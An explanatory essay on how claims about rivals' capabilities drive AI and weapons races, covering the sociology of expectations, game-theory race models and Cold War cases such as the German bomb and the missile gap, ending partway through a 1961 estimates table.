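# How beliefs about rivals' AI drive military and commercial AI races

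## How expectations about technology shape what gets built

Governments and companies often cite a rival's work as their reason for building artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg was making a rival claim, which is a statement that an adversary or competitor is building a capability, or will build it because people can imagine it. AI companies make such claims about one another, and armed forces made them about bombers and missiles decades before anyone made them about AI.

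People usually act on a claim about a rival before they can check it. It therefore matters where such claims come from, how they shape budgets and doctrine (a military's official account of how it will fight, which guides what it buys and how it trains), and whether acting on them makes them true. Some past claims were right, others were false, and some rivals did not respond as predicted. Most of the tools for sorting these cases come from the sociology of expectations, which grew out of research on civilian innovation, and the study of arms races.

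### The sociology of expectations

In the sociology of expectations, an expectation is a publicly shared statement about what a technology will be able to do, which leads people to act before the technology can do it. The field studies how such statements attract money, people and rules. Until the 1980s, scholars of innovation had mostly asked how fast new technologies spread. Historians and economists then began to ask why engineers and firms pursued one design and dropped another when nobody could know which would be profitable, and the field grew out of that question.

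In *Promising technology*, an early doctoral thesis on this subject, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente (1993) argued that promises play a part in every phase of innovation and that people convert them into requirements. The thesis traces this at three scales: a single research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations set the agenda and shielded the project; the rise of membrane technology as a field; and the worldwide race for high-definition television.

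Ten years later, in *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) described the approach as a shift from predicting the future to studying how people use talk about it to gather resources, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty. Scholars had founded the field's Expectations Network the year before, in 2002. Van Lente and Brown later co-wrote an editorial with two colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), and researchers have since applied the approach to national AI strategies.

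The sociology of expectations explains how a statement comes to have effects, whether or not it is accurate. A correct forecast of a useful drug and a baseless one can raise money in the same way, and for a while nobody can tell them apart. Determining whether a statement was accurate takes separate evidence.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's best-known idea is the promise-requirement cycle, in which an accepted promise about a technology becomes a task that others feel obliged to carry out. Van Lente and Arie Rip, a sociologist of science, developed the idea in a 1998 study of membranes, thin barriers that let some molecules in a liquid or gas through and block others.

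The cycle starts when somebody makes a vague promise, such as that membranes will matter and that a field called membrane technology exists or soon will. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, points out that "biotechnology" and "nanotechnology" also began as labels, and that naming a technology already gives people something to discuss and fund.

Next, other people put the promise on their own agendas, largely by watching each other. At conferences and in interviews, van Lente kept hearing people ask what Shell was planning, what was in Japan's research programmes, and how far the companies in California had got. Engineers seldom said they had entered the field to solve a technical problem. They talked instead about boats they might miss and trains that nobody could stop.

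Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how people turn a vague early picture of a technology into more specific functions it should perform, then use those functions to justify funding a project. Inside the project, researchers can work for years on something that would fail at once in an open market. Innovation scholars call such a protected space a niche.

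By this stage, researchers who took the money have to show progress towards the functions they promised. Firms outside the field take others' projects as proof that the field is real, so a manager who stays out has to explain why. One interviewee even took the sociologists' own research as evidence, reasoning that if a university researcher was already writing the history of membrane technology, there must be something in it. When results come in, people revise the promise up or down, and the cycle starts again. Over several rounds the gap between the promise and the working technology may close, though Borup and Konrad warn that it does not always.

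The cycle affects which technologies exist as well as how much money they get. Joly describes how several options narrow to one promise, which becomes a set of requirements and then comes to seem necessary. Options that nobody supports early on tend to disappear, because a technology improves as people use it, build complements to it and learn its quirks. Joly's example is farming, where investment in genetically modified crops crowded out ecological methods that might have done as well, though nobody can now prove they would have. The same problem arises with weapons, because a state that has spent twenty years on one system has no test results from the alternative it did not build to compare it with.

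Van Lente used high-definition television to illustrate the promise of technology in general. Specific promises depend on broader ones. A new material seems worth funding because people expect membranes to be important, and they find that plausible because they expect technology to progress. Society leaves it to engineers to say where progress will come, and blames them if the country then falls behind. In the 1980s Japan's public broadcaster wanted the world to adopt its analogue high-definition system. European governments and firms responded with their own analogue system, which they abandoned in 1993, after American engineers had shown that digital television would work better. Europe's claim about its rival was accurate, since the Japanese system was real, but the claim still led Europe to spend heavily on a standard that hardly anyone used.

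### Beliefs that make themselves true

The American sociologist Robert Merton, who defined the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, meant a belief that is false at first but becomes true because people act on it. This is narrower than what people often mean when they say of such races that the expectation fulfilled itself. In Merton's example, which Joly repeats, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

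The example depends on the bank having been sound. If it was already insolvent, the depositors in the queue judged correctly and only hastened its failure. Writers on technology tend to drop this condition. Joly comes close to doing so with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Once the industry treated it as a law, companies planned and spent to keep to it. The expectation had a real effect, but the forecast was unproved rather than false, and it came true through a great deal of work.

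The strict sense of "self-fulfilling prophecy" is worth keeping for claims about rivals, because anyone who uses the term is accusing people who feared a weapon of causing their rival to build it. That accusation is wrong if the rival was building the weapon anyway. The strict sense is harder to apply to predictions of what a rival will do, since a prediction is not plainly false when it is made. The workable test is what the rival would have done if nobody had acted on the prediction. The reverse of Merton's case is also possible. A state may correctly predict that a rival will build something, respond early, and so persuade the rival to give up.

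### Hype, disappointment and who is certain

Most inflated promises collapse rather than fulfil themselves. Borup and Konrad describe hype-disappointment cycles in which expectations gain strength for some years and then, sometimes suddenly, lose their power to coordinate people. They may grow again later in the same or a changed form.

Brown and Michael studied one such case in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer seemed about to stop the human body from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, nearly all the researchers, surgeons and officials Brown and Michael interviewed described early promise followed by disappointment. Yet the old expectation still affected who sat on the body overseeing the field. A government regulator explained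 that it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because its founders had been thinking of whole organs, not cells for the brain.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the lesson applied to stem cells, then the new hope. A kidney surgeon who admitted misjudging xenotransplantation thought stem cells would progress quite quickly because they did not go "against basic biology". A researcher at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish laboratory known for cloning, expected them to meet the same barriers and attributed the optimism to the pursuit of money.

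Brown and Michael explain the difference using the "certainty trough", an idea the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed in research on the guidance of nuclear missiles. Uncertainty, plotted against distance from the research, is lowest in the middle. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they have watched experiments go wrong and know what the published figure leaves out. Those who use the knowledge without making it, such as managers, funders and loyal customers, are the least uncertain, because they rely on the results without having seen how shaky they were. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise or back a competing one.

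Brown and Michael acknowledge that scientists who are raising money sound very certain, which complicates the model. They explain that the same person can express doubt as a researcher and make promises as an entrepreneur. The incentives encourage this, because a company's founders gain from a rise in its share price now, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the consequences if the technology fails later. But this explanation makes the model harder to test, because both a scientist's confidence and a scientist's doubt now fit it. The interviews were also few, and Brown and Michael call them a "small fieldwork snapshot". The trough is best taken as a reason to ask how a confident speaker is involved with the technology, and it cannot settle whether the speaker is right.

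They are more critical of the familiar curve of hype followed by disappointment. People who use it tend to judge how young a technology is by how excited everyone sounds, and then explain the excitement by the technology's youth, which is circular. A technology can also disappoint and still succeed later. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically edited pig kidney into a living patient, which suggests that the predictions made for such transplants in the 1990s were wrong about the date but at least partly right about the technology. Claims about a rival's technology can be wrong about the date too, and a state that arms against a weapon twenty years early has still made an expensive mistake.

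### What a rival adds to a promise

A promise about a technology leaves people free to wait. A hospital that doubts pig kidney transplants, for example, can let other hospitals try them first. Waiting seems riskier when a rival is pursuing the same technology, because the rival's progress sets a deadline. Joly notes that advocates of new technology in Europe regularly cite global competition as the reason to hurry. They argue that the gains compound, so latecomers will find no place left. This argument works without an exact date, as long as people believe the rival might finish first.

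A manager who was sceptical about membranes risked looking slow, but an official who is sceptical about an enemy's weapon risks seeming willing to leave the country undefended. Funding a weapon that proves unnecessary wastes money, while refusing one that proves vital might lose a war. Even a small chance that the claim is true can therefore seem to justify a large programme. Game theorists set out this argument with payoffs and probabilities.

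Claims about rivals' technology are also unusually hard to check. Xenotransplantation's setbacks were public. Trials slipped, and the kidney patients' associations that had pushed hard for it lowered their hopes when they learned of the hurdles. A weapons laboratory hides its failures from the enemy, whose intelligence services keep secret most of what they learn about it, so legislators and voters get a conclusion without the evidence. When spies find nothing, one analyst may infer that there is nothing to find and another that the rival hides it well. Competition itself makes evidence scarcer. Brown and Michael, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, observe that the more acute competition becomes, the further competitors push their plans into the future and out of each other's sight. The disappointment that ends hype about a civilian technology may therefore come years late when the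 hype is about a rival's programme. This doesn't show that claims about rivals are usually false, since secrecy hides real programmes too.

If the certainty trough also applies to intelligence about rivals, the officials who write budgets are badly placed to judge how uncertain that intelligence is. They rely on assessments that others compile and seldom see the fragments of evidence behind them. The analysts who do see the evidence would be more hesitant, but much of their hesitation can be lost when their findings are summarized for officials. This is an inference from MacKenzie's model and needs to be checked in each case.

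The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it arms too. This can happen even if neither state wants a war, because each sees its own weapons as defensive but cannot be sure of the other's. For some technologies, defensive and offensive uses hardly differ. An AI model that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in other countries' networks. Several rounds of this reaction can produce an arms race, in which rivals build up arms unusually fast because of each other. Whether the competition over AI qualifies is disputed, partly because so much of the spending goes to commercial products that would have customers even without a rival state.

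The security dilemma resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, and people often confuse the two. Merton's prophecy starts with a false belief, but a security dilemma can start with a true one. A state may count its rival's missiles correctly and misjudge only their purpose, or be unable to tell what that purpose is.

Mirror-imaging, an error of judgement that can feed either process, means assuming that a rival wants and plans what one would want and plan oneself. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote a standard guide to analysts' mistakes, described it as filling gaps in knowledge about the other side with what the analyst's own side would do. A claim about a rival can therefore arise without any information about that rival. Analysts may reason that because their own engineers can imagine a weapon and their own generals would want it, the rival's generals must want it too and its engineers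 must be working on it. The rival may in fact lack the money, have a different kind of war in mind, or have concluded that the weapon will not work. But the guess may also be correct, since engineers on both sides face the same physics and often read the same journals.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions separate these possibilities, and the same four apply to a bomber in the 1950s and to an AI programme in 2026:

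1. Was the rival claim accurate when people made it?
2. Did it change money or doctrine?
3. Did the rival respond to that change?
4. Would the same have happened without the claim?

A claim about a rival is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense only if it was inaccurate, it changed spending or doctrine, and the rival responded by building something it had not been building and would not otherwise have built. If the claim was accurate, it was a warning, even if a race followed. If it was false and the rival never responded, the result was waste. If the programme would have gone ahead without the claim, the claim was a justification for something officials or executives wanted for other reasons, such as jobs, profit or competition between the army and the air force.

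That last possibility is the main objection to the whole approach. Calling an expectation influential does not show that it caused anything. Speeches about a rival and spending on a weapon may rise together because another event, such as a war or a change of government, caused both. Scholars in the field say much the same. Brown and Michael insist that representations of the future "must be analytically distinguished from actual events or effects themselves", and add that many imagined futures never came about. The sociologist Ann Mische, whose caution *Between temporalities imaginaries and imagination* takes up, warned that trying to pinpoint the "real social effects" of particular imagined futures can mislead. The membrane study shows in detail how people persuaded one another to pursue a field, but it has this weakness too. Without a comparison case in which nobody made the promise, it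 cannot show how much membrane research there would have been anyway.

Historians cannot run that experiment either, but dated documents come closest to it. If a claim about a rival caused a programme, it should appear before the decision, and in the decision-makers' private papers as well as in the speeches they gave to win votes. Memoirs are weaker evidence because, as Brown and Michael point out, people commonly revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. The same problem applies to Brown and Michael's own interviews, which asked people to recall their hopes from ten years before.

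Budgets are a second kind of evidence, if there is something to compare them with. A rise in spending that began before the claim about the rival, or continued at the same rate after it, is evidence that the claim didn't cause the rise. So is a programme that continues unchanged after its sponsors learn that the rival has no such weapon. If spending shifts sharply towards the specific capability the rival supposedly had, and away from related ones, the claim probably influenced the decision.

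Only the rival's own records can show whether it responded, and why. A weapon that appears in one country five years after its enemy began building one may be a response, or it may come from a plan that was already ten years old. An order or committee minute that cites the enemy's programme can show which. Many such records are now open for the wars and standoffs of the twentieth century, though far more on the American side than on the Soviet. Almost none are open for the AI programmes of the 2020s, whether in Washington, Beijing or the companies, so researchers must rely on published budgets, official strategies and the visible timing of each side's moves.

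## When believing a rival will race produces a race

A belief about a rival can be self-fulfilling only if the gains and losses from racing follow a certain pattern. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, specifies that pattern exactly.

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race to build a new weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows one state's payoffs, with higher numbers being better. The other state's payoffs mirror these.

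| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, because racing costs money and adds danger, but a state that restrains alone gets the worst result. Let p be the probability that a state assigns to its rival racing. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Racing is the better choice once p exceeds 1/3.

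A state may therefore race even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back. At p = 0.4, racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4. If the rival then notices the programme, its best reply is to race as well, since racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. Both states end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would each have had if both had held back, and the first concludes that it was right to worry. If the rival would otherwise have held back, this is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense. The rival must notice or expect the programme, because otherwise the first state's belief cannot affect what the rival does.

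If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3p and restraint 4 − 4p, so racing is better at every value of p. A state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Its leaders might still claim in speeches that the rival will race, but the race would happen without that claim.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses two games to explain why states that want peace may still arm. The first is the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each desert to chase a rabbit. The second is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, provided they play only once. But if the states expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, so their beliefs about each other matter in this game too.

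Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. In the first game, for example, if the payoff from restraining alone rises from 0 to 1, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and if the payoff falls to −7, the threshold falls to 1/10. American officials disagreed over this payoff when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely come second, while advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

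Analysts can also bias the result by leaving out an outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum recommended building after comparing Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build. Omitting that outcome, the 4 in the table, makes racing look best whatever the rival does.

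### Which game describes AI

People who disagree about AI races often disagree about these payoffs. Some expect the first AGI to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This makes restraining alone look much worse, so even a small p is enough to justify racing. It may also make racing alone look better than mutual restraint, in which case racing looks like the better choice at any value of p.

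*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing reduces an economy's security whether or not its rival pauses. But the formula has no term for an accident that harms both sides, so this conclusion largely follows from how the paper defines security.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing, which they set out as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second objection applies only if the opponent might otherwise have held back, as in the stag hunt.

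*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe from losing control of superintelligent AI. If the states think a catastrophe would be a small loss compared with the gain from winning, both race. If they think the loss would be large enough, both pause regardless of what the other does. In between, they face a stag hunt, which the authors call the world of "Trust". Each state then prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. In another case, the leader pauses while the state that is behind races to catch up.

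The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only a slower pace is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. In these models, a claim about a rival can change the outcome only when people think the technology is dangerous enough to make restraint attractive but not so dangerous that they would stop even if the rival did not.

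The danger that decision-makers perceive is what matters, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising. Their evidence includes public opinion polls and open letters from researchers, which are a poor guide to what officials in Washington or Beijing believe.

### How ambiguous reports change the estimate

In practice, governments estimate p from evidence, and most evidence about a secret programme is ambiguous. Suppose a government starts with p = 0.20, and its analysts find that a rival's research programme could serve either a weapon or ordinary science. They would see ambiguous evidence like this 90% of the time if the rival is racing, and 50% of the time if it is not.

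Bayes' rule gives the correct change in p. The first report multiplies the odds that the rival is racing by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. This raises the odds from 0.25 (0.20 to 0.80) to 0.45 and p to 0.31, just below the threshold of 1/3. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 1.8 again and raises p to 0.45. The government should now race, although neither report showed a weapon and the rival is still more likely than not to be holding back.

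If the second report merely repeats the first, p should stay at 0.31. Two agencies may have relied on the same informant, or a newspaper may have quoted an official who had read the original report. Even if nobody lies, a government that counts the same evidence twice raises p to 0.45 and starts a race that the evidence did not justify.

A clear negative finding is more useful here than an ambiguous positive one. If the analysts find nothing ambiguous, p falls from 0.20 to about 0.05. This is one reason inspection can help in a stag hunt, as Jervis points out, though even perfect inspection cannot show what a rival will want in ten years.

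Governments can also misread a rival's reaction. During the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that only a guilty nation would feel threatened by the treaty. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a state that considers its own arms obviously defensive will take any objection as proof of aggression. But a frightened rival would also object and arm, so these reactions are weak evidence that a rival was already planning to attack.

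### How a few committed racers can make everyone arm

In the examples so far, a government knows its rival's payoffs and is unsure only of what the rival will choose. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied what happens when each side is unsure what the other wants. Each government privately knows how much it would dislike acquiring new weapons, for financial, political and moral reasons. Nearly all prefer that nobody arms. A few would arm whatever the rival did, and no government can tell whether its rival is one of them.

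To see how far this small doubt can spread, suppose governments' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10, having weapons that the rival lacks is worth 0.5, and being caught unarmed costs 12. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.5 will arm in any case. Some with slightly higher costs will then arm in case they face one of that 5%, which raises the share to 11%. This gives others a reason to arm, raising the share to 17%, then 25%, then 34%. The share reaches 100% after nine such steps of reasoning, all of which can take place before anyone has built a weapon.

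Baliga and Sjöström proved that everyone arms in the only equilibrium, however rare the committed racers are, if the costs of arming are distributed in a certain way. For every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least c. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the reasoning that leads everyone to arm breaks down and some hold back. It also breaks down if both sides know what one of them wants.

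Each of these governments correctly believes that its rival is probably peaceful and correctly predicts that the rival will arm anyway. Their situation is closer to a security dilemma than to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mirror-imaging plays no part, because the model assumes that a government can infer nothing about its rival's wishes from its own.

Talk can prevent the race even when nobody can enforce a promise. But every government, however aggressive, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the most aggressive governments and the peaceful ones both send a friendly message, while moderately tough governments send a hostile one. The tough ones accept a higher risk of facing an armed rival because they care most about knowing what it will do. If both messages are hostile, neither side arms, and if the messages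 differ, both arm. After two friendly messages the peaceful governments hold back, although a few of them will be deceived by an aggressive rival.

This works because the middle group sends the hostile message and so no longer mixes with those claiming to be peaceful, and fear could spread only through that group. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero. Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides want to race anyway. Even the stag hunt has another equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the messages.

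### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that accurate information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In its model, teams are already racing to build the first powerful AI and cannot drop out, so the model concerns how recklessly they race. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

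The results depend on how much each team minds losing ("enmity" in the model). At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two such teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. When both capabilities are known, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety until the rival has nothing to gain by cutting further.

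With less enmity and a narrower range of capability, openness can be safer than private knowledge. If enmity is half the maximum and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% when each team knows both teams' capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability.

The stronger team always wins in this model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In their model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances of winning,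 and public information reduces the risk.

They illustrate the model with cases such as the space race, in which the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry, and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race. These cases show how the mechanism might work but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of openness and distance. A wide gap may not make bitter enemies safer, since in the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed* a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

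Armstrong's team and Emery-Xu's team both assume that what states know about each other is correct. A leader that wrongly thought a rival was close behind would presumably cut back on safety too, but neither model includes false reports.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With one set of illustrative values, both race until disaster if each puts the chance that the other is this type above about 91%. Between 83% and 91%, either stopping or racing can be stable. Below 83%, two sensible firms will probably stop, and are more likely to do so the more they trust each other. These firms can stop despite far more suspicion than the states in the first table because the disaster they face is so likely.

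In this model, detecting a rival's stop faster makes stopping first less risky, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At some levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring therefore destroys an agreement, while a larger improvement would restore it.

There is some evidence that people race when they expect a rival to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. It concludes that unsafe choices arose from the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk, at 10%, 60% or 90%, and kept the competition the same, so it is weaker evidence about what competition causes. The participants also had no ministries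 or shareholders to answer to, unlike decision-makers in real military and commercial races.

### Who gains from a high estimate

These models treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker that wants an accurate estimate of p. In practice, estimates pass through intelligence agencies, armed services, contractors and companies, and some of these organizations gain if the estimate is above the threshold. For example, a contractor that would build the weapon gets paid whether or not the rival was racing.

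Models that include such interests treat them as part of the payoffs. Jervis observes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make arms attractive in themselves, which makes cooperation harder. Baliga and Sjöström mention that arming can please an important constituency, which lowers a government's cost of arming. Neither covers an agency that changes what the decision-maker believes without changing the payoffs.

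It could do so without inventing anything. Suppose an agency examines ten of the rival's research programmes, using the same odds as before. A racing rival should produce about nine ambiguous findings and a restrained rival about five. The agency finds only two, which is strong evidence that the rival is holding back. It sends the minister only those two findings. Both are true and independent. A minister who does not know about the other eight programmes will raise p from 0.20 to 0.45 and approve the programme.

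## The German bomb, the missile gap and the nuclear bomber, 1939–1967

In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Szilard wrote that uranium might make a bomb powerful enough to destroy a whole port, and warned that German scientists were already at work. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but the warning led to little spending for more than two years. The government's first appropriation was $6,000 for uranium oxide. By November 1941 it had spent only about $300,000 on fission research, according to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013).

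### The German bomb

The physicists had good reasons to worry. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. By the summer of 1940 Germany controlled Europe's most productive uranium mine, in Czechoslovakia, and the only European plant that made heavy water, in Norway. Heavy water helps sustain a chain reaction in a reactor by slowing neutrons. Many scientists in America had studied in Germany and knew who was still there. Werner Heisenberg, the best known, toured American universities in the summer of 1939, turned down every job his colleagues there offered him and went home. Most of these colleagues concluded that he would help Germany in a war.

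There was much less evidence of what Germany was doing than of what it could do. In June 1942 Szilard told Arthur Compton, who led reactor research in Chicago, that the Germans had a chain reaction going. Szilard had heard this from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist, newly arrived from Switzerland. The story was false. Three weeks later Compton wrote that he did not see how the United States could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something. American guesses at the German lead ranged from six months to three years.

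Governments spent large sums only once scientists thought a bomb was practical. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. They argued that if Germany had such a weapon, the best reply would be to threaten to use one in return. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that winter, and the army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, which had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war.

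Germany gave up on an industrial programme at almost the same time. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* found that German research had kept pace with British and American work until the end of 1941. Project scientists then recommended building a reactor and producing bomb material on an industrial scale. The army's weapons office refused because the war was going badly, materials were scarce and a bomb was a long way off. Many accounts, including Houghton's, date the decision to June 1942, when Heisenberg and other scientists met the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Walker shows that the army had decided more than half a year earlier, and that Heisenberg later attributed the decision to the Speer meeting because he had played a large part in it.

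Szilard's claim was therefore roughly accurate when he made it. It had become false by the time the United States spent heavily in response to it, but nobody in America knew that. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took charge of atomic intelligence in 1943, and a mission called Alsos began following the Allied armies across Europe in search of German scientists.

The Alsos mission entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several physicists disguised as medical staff in a hospital. They revealed little, but letters and papers they had left behind showed that in August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun building experimental reactors. The Germans had separated no useful quantity of uranium-235 and were some way from a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist,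 judged that Germany was about where the United States had been in 1940. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that there was no need to hurry the attack on Germany to forestall a bomb.

Goudsmit was right that Germany had no bomb but wrong about why. After the war he wrote that the Germans had imagined a bomb as a reactor running out of control and had not seriously considered plutonium. Walker found that they had understood both matters well enough. In 1942 the German army estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The historian Wellerstein (2016) calls this estimate "spot-on" in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*.

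The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that there would be no German bomb, but hardly anyone else left. Officials had begun considering other targets long before Strasbourg. In May 1943 the project's supervising committee discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In a passage quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. In January 1945 the government gave Alsos more staff, and its new task was to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands.

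Germany did not know how large the American programme was, so it never responded to it. Wellerstein writes that one reason Germany failed to build a bomb was that the Germans "lacked the fear of an Allied project that the Allies had of them."

The Soviet Union did respond. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Spies supplied better evidence, and a small laboratory opened in 1943. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria. Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium bomb with help from stolen designs and tested their copy in August 1949.

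American intelligence had expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest. Houghton blames an intelligence service that had fallen apart after the war, and analysts who knew so little about the Soviet project that they extrapolated from the American and German ones. This form of mirror-imaging led them to underestimate Soviet progress.

None of this fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the false belief was about Germany, which built nothing in response, while the Soviet Union reacted to a real American bomb. Fear of Germany did bring that bomb about sooner, because it drove the refugees who pressed for the work. Without them, the United States might have decided, as Germany did, that a bomb would come too late for the war. Wellerstein considers the American decision the unusual one, since it rested on a risky forecast and the project "barely pulled it off". But fission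 was public knowledge, so some country would probably have built a bomb within a decade or two. Some people now call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the original project had no rival in the race for most of its existence.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

Early in 1957, American intelligence agencies concluded in *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) that the Soviet missile programme was extensive and had very high priority. They also expected a shortage of electronic equipment to restrict production until about 1958. That August the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

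A month later a committee of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither, whom President Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended raising planned American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending about $44 billion extra over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and rejected most of the recommendations. But the committee's conclusions soon reached the newspapers, and Democrats began to speak of a "missile gap".

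Sputnik also led the Defense Department to found the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA, in February 1958 to avoid another technological surprise. At first it ran space and missile-defence projects that the army, navy and air force had been fighting over. It lost most of the space work within two years, but the agency survived. Because its job was to prevent surprise, it did not depend on any single claim about a rival and could outlast all of them. In the 1980s it launched a large AI programme after Japan announced one.

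The agencies lowered their official forecasts of Soviet missile strength almost every time they revised them. In August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 in mid-1961. The services and the CIA then disagreed, as CIA staff recorded in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The table gives their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs on launchers, followed by two later estimates of the number of launchers.

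| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | |

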